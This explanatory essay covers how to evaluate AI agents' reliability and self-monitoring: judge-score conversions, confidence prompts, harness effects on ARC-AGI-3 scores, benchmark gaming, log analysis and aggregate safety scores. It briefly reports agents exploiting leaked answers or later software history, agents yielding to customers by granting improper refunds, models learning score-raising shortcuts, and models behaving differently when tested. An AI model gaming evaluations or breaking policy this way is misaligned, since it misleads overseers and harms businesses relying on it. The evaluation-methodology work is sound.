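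GPT-4o judged the safety violations in the Princeton study, and Rabanser and colleagues leave human checks of its verdicts to future work. Their conversion of its ratings also makes violations look milder. GPT-4o rates each error from 0 to 10, and under its instructions 3.5 to 5.5 is medium, 6 to 8 is high, and 8.5 or more is critical. The researchers then count ratings up to 5.5 as low, up to 8 as medium, and above 8 as high. An error rated 7, such as exposing a customer's personal data, therefore counts as medium. The study's conclusion that most violations were low to moderate depends partly on this conversion.

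### How the tester asks for confidence

A confidence score depends on the wording of the prompt that asks for it as well as on the system. The Princeton study's prompt labels ranges of scores with words, such as "good confidence, minor doubts" for 61 to 80. An agent that would describe its doubts as minor might choose 70 because of that label, even if such runs succeed only 40% of the time.

The prompt also asks whether the agent ran into errors. This is sensible, but it directs the agent to evidence anyone could find in the transcript. To see whether the agent's confidence adds anything to that evidence, the tester can rank the runs by number of error messages and compare that ranking's AUROC with the AUROC of the agent's confidence.

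GAIA and tau-bench use different prompts. The GAIA prompt covers whether the agent checked several sources and used the right answer format, while the tau-bench prompt covers whether it completed all the necessary steps. Differences in calibration between the benchmarks may therefore come partly from the prompts.

If the program can't read a number in the agent's reply, it calculates a confidence value from the number of errors in the run. That value comes from the scaffold, and a model that often ignores the required format will have more such values. It's better to treat these replies as missing, report how many each model had, and recalculate the scores under the worst assumption about them.

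If answers are sensitive to how a question is asked, the tester can use two scales and two wordings on copies of the same runs and report the range of results. If a new wording raises every confidence value by ten points, calibration changes but AUROC doesn't, because the order of the runs is the same. If the order changes too, the tester has no stable measure of confidence, as with MIRROR, whose five methods barely agreed.

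### Credit that belongs to the scaffold

One example of a scaffold effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a task benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that doesn't test self-monitoring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for the model, one for each harness, published on the same day in September 2026. The Standard harness, ARC Prize's usual scaffold, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

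| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Someone who saw only the Provider Adapter scores would draw a very different conclusion about how well the model learns new games than someone who saw only the Standard scores.

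The usual mistake is to compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how coverage, including TNW's own, put Astra's 99.9% alongside the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but part of the apparent gap came from the difference in harnesses.

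OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier by reading Sol's game records. As it explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra also show a large effect.

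ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own tools. It now labels and reports both scores, and neither is the single correct measure of a model. The scaffold that matters most to a buyer is the one their business will use.

The same problem can affect a test of self-monitoring. An agent may fail to track its token budget because the scaffold deleted its earlier reasoning. To separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, the tester runs at least two models in each of two scaffolds. If both models improve by a similar amount in the second scaffold, the gain comes from the scaffold. If only one improves, the gain is specific to that combination of model and scaffold, and is weak evidence of how the model would perform in other scaffolds. Running a trivial agent in the scaffold, like the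 agent with no memory that Zhang and colleagues considered, also helps show how much the scaffold achieves by itself.

### Training that raises the score without the property

Once developers train against a benchmark, its scores can rise without any improvement in the property it is meant to measure. Rabanser and colleagues warn that gaming reliability scores could create a false sense of security. Scores can also rise without cheating. Bean and colleagues point out that methods that do well on a popular benchmark survive and spread, so the field gradually adapts to its particular questions.

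Three shortcuts are especially easy to learn in tests of self-monitoring and stability.

| What the system learns | Why the score rises | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| To hedge in every answer | The scoring rewards expressions of doubt | Include questions that it reliably gets right, and give credit only for doubting more when it is wrong |
| To recite a description of itself | The description matches the answer key | Change the fact, for example by adding or removing a tool |
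| To give the same answer every time | The scoring rewards agreement between answers | Include pairs of questions that need different answers |

Hughes and Nguyen scored GPT-5.2 Pro's answers about itself in a way that is open to the first shortcut. Acknowledging uncertainty earned a third of the marks, so a model could get many of those marks by adding a careful-sounding disclaimer to every answer. The rubric called for doubts that suited the model, but a developer could train a model to produce those too.

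Hidden variants are unpublished new versions of the test items. Fresh perturbations introduce a kind of disturbance that the published test doesn't contain. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions automatically, for example by renaming fields or changing the rate of tool faults. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items back and adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps detect whether a benchmark has ended up in training data. They cite the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where models' scores dropped significantly on newly written questions of the same kind.

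A model may score lower on new items because it learned a shortcut in training or simply because the new items are harder. Comparing it with a version from before the training helps distinguish these explanations. The invented scores below show how well an agent hands over the jobs it would fail.

| Items | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
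| Hidden variants | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Fresh perturbations | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

This agent gained almost as much on the hidden variants as on the published items, so it hasn't memorised the published ones. But it learned to respond to the kinds of failure it trained on and barely improved at noticing others, which testing on hidden variants alone would not have shown.

Hidden items also become less reliable with repeated use. A developer who submits 50 versions of a model and releases the one that scores best has partly fitted it to the hidden set, even without seeing any of the items. Testers can limit the number of submissions and replace the set regularly. Neither measure helps if a model can tell whenever it is being tested and behaves differently.

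### Reading the logs

A log records what the agent received, what it did and how the scoring program graded the result. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need logs because two runs can end in the same result for different reasons. In one example, agents found a bug fix in the later history of the software they were supposed to repair. Evaluators can also find scores that are too low by reading logs. A scoring error underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% on HCAST, a set of software tasks.

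Logs can also show behavior that the score doesn't measure. In 13 of the 25 sound airline tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the company's policy. Kirgis and colleagues used a model judge to look for runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. The comparison uses only 13 tasks and relies on a model's judgments, but an airline would want to investigate the difference before choosing between the two agents.

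Their procedure has four steps, which also suit a test of self-monitoring. Suppose the owner of the online shop wants to know whether her agent notices that an exchange has failed:

1. **Choose the claim.** The claim here is that the agent detects its own failed exchanges. Finding one disastrous run would require only a careful search, but estimating how often the agent notices requires reliable labels for every run.
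2. **Check that the log is complete.** It must contain the policy, the tools' replies and the final result, or a reader can't tell what the agent could have noticed.
3. **Write a rule for labelling runs and test it.** "The agent noticed" might mean that it mentioned the failure or looked up the order again before replying. People then label runs that nobody used in writing the rule, to see how often the judge agrees with them.
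4. **Relate the labels to the results.** The owner compares how often the label appears in successful and failed runs.

The comparison in step 4 prevents the common mistake of assuming that a worrying behaviour inflated an agent's score. If an agent looks for leaked answers in 10% of its runs and fails all of those runs, the behaviour is still worrying, but it can't have inflated the score. The comparison also checks the labelling rule. If the label "noticed a failure" appears mostly in runs without a failure, it probably reflects a cautious writing style.

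Logs are good evidence of what the agent did and what information it had. They don't show everything that happens inside a model, and written reasoning can leave out what influenced an action.

They also help with construct validity. Bean and colleagues recommend checking whether failures on a benchmark correlate with something other than the property it is supposed to measure. If most of the shop agent's low scores for self-monitoring come from replies in the wrong format, the benchmark is partly a test of formatting. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require structured formats such as JSON. The tester can measure formatting skill separately or let the agent try again when only the format is wrong.

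*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes convergent validity, the principle that tests of the same property should give related scores. But two tests of self-monitoring that use the same lenient judge or the same confidence prompt will give related scores partly because they share the same errors, so two bad tests can appear to confirm each other. Related scores are better evidence of validity when the tests use different judges, formats and reference records.

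### When a total hides a severe weakness

An average lets a strength in one area make up for a failure in another. An agent that scores 0.95 for consistency, 0.95 for robustness and 0.20 for predictability averages 0.70, the same as an agent that scores 0.70 on all three. A shop that relies on the agent to flag its own mistakes could use the second agent but not the first.

Multiplying the frequency of violations by their severity doesn't solve the problem. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety this way:

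safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity)

An agent that commits minor violations, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of runs gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent that commits violations of the highest severity, 1.0, in 1% of runs. The second agent might be deleting customers' records. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because of rare disasters like this.

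Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues propose a stricter rule for banks and similar firms in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft dated September 2026. Their profile sets minimum levels, or "floors", for an agent's performance. If the agent doesn't meet a safety floor, the firm can't issue the profile, however good the agent's average performance is.

The profile applies to one installation, including its model, scaffold, tools and access rights, so a new model or an extra tool can invalidate it. It records how much the agent may do without approval and who produced the evidence, a distinction that a single number would hide. A firm's own description of its agent supports only an "asserted" profile, and tests in the firm's environment support a "validated" one. For a "verified" profile, a qualified independent assessor has to run those tests.

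Even with zero violations, 100 runs are too few to establish a violation rate below 1%, as with false alarms in the concept-injection tests. The firm should therefore compare the floor with the upper end of the confidence interval for the violation rate.
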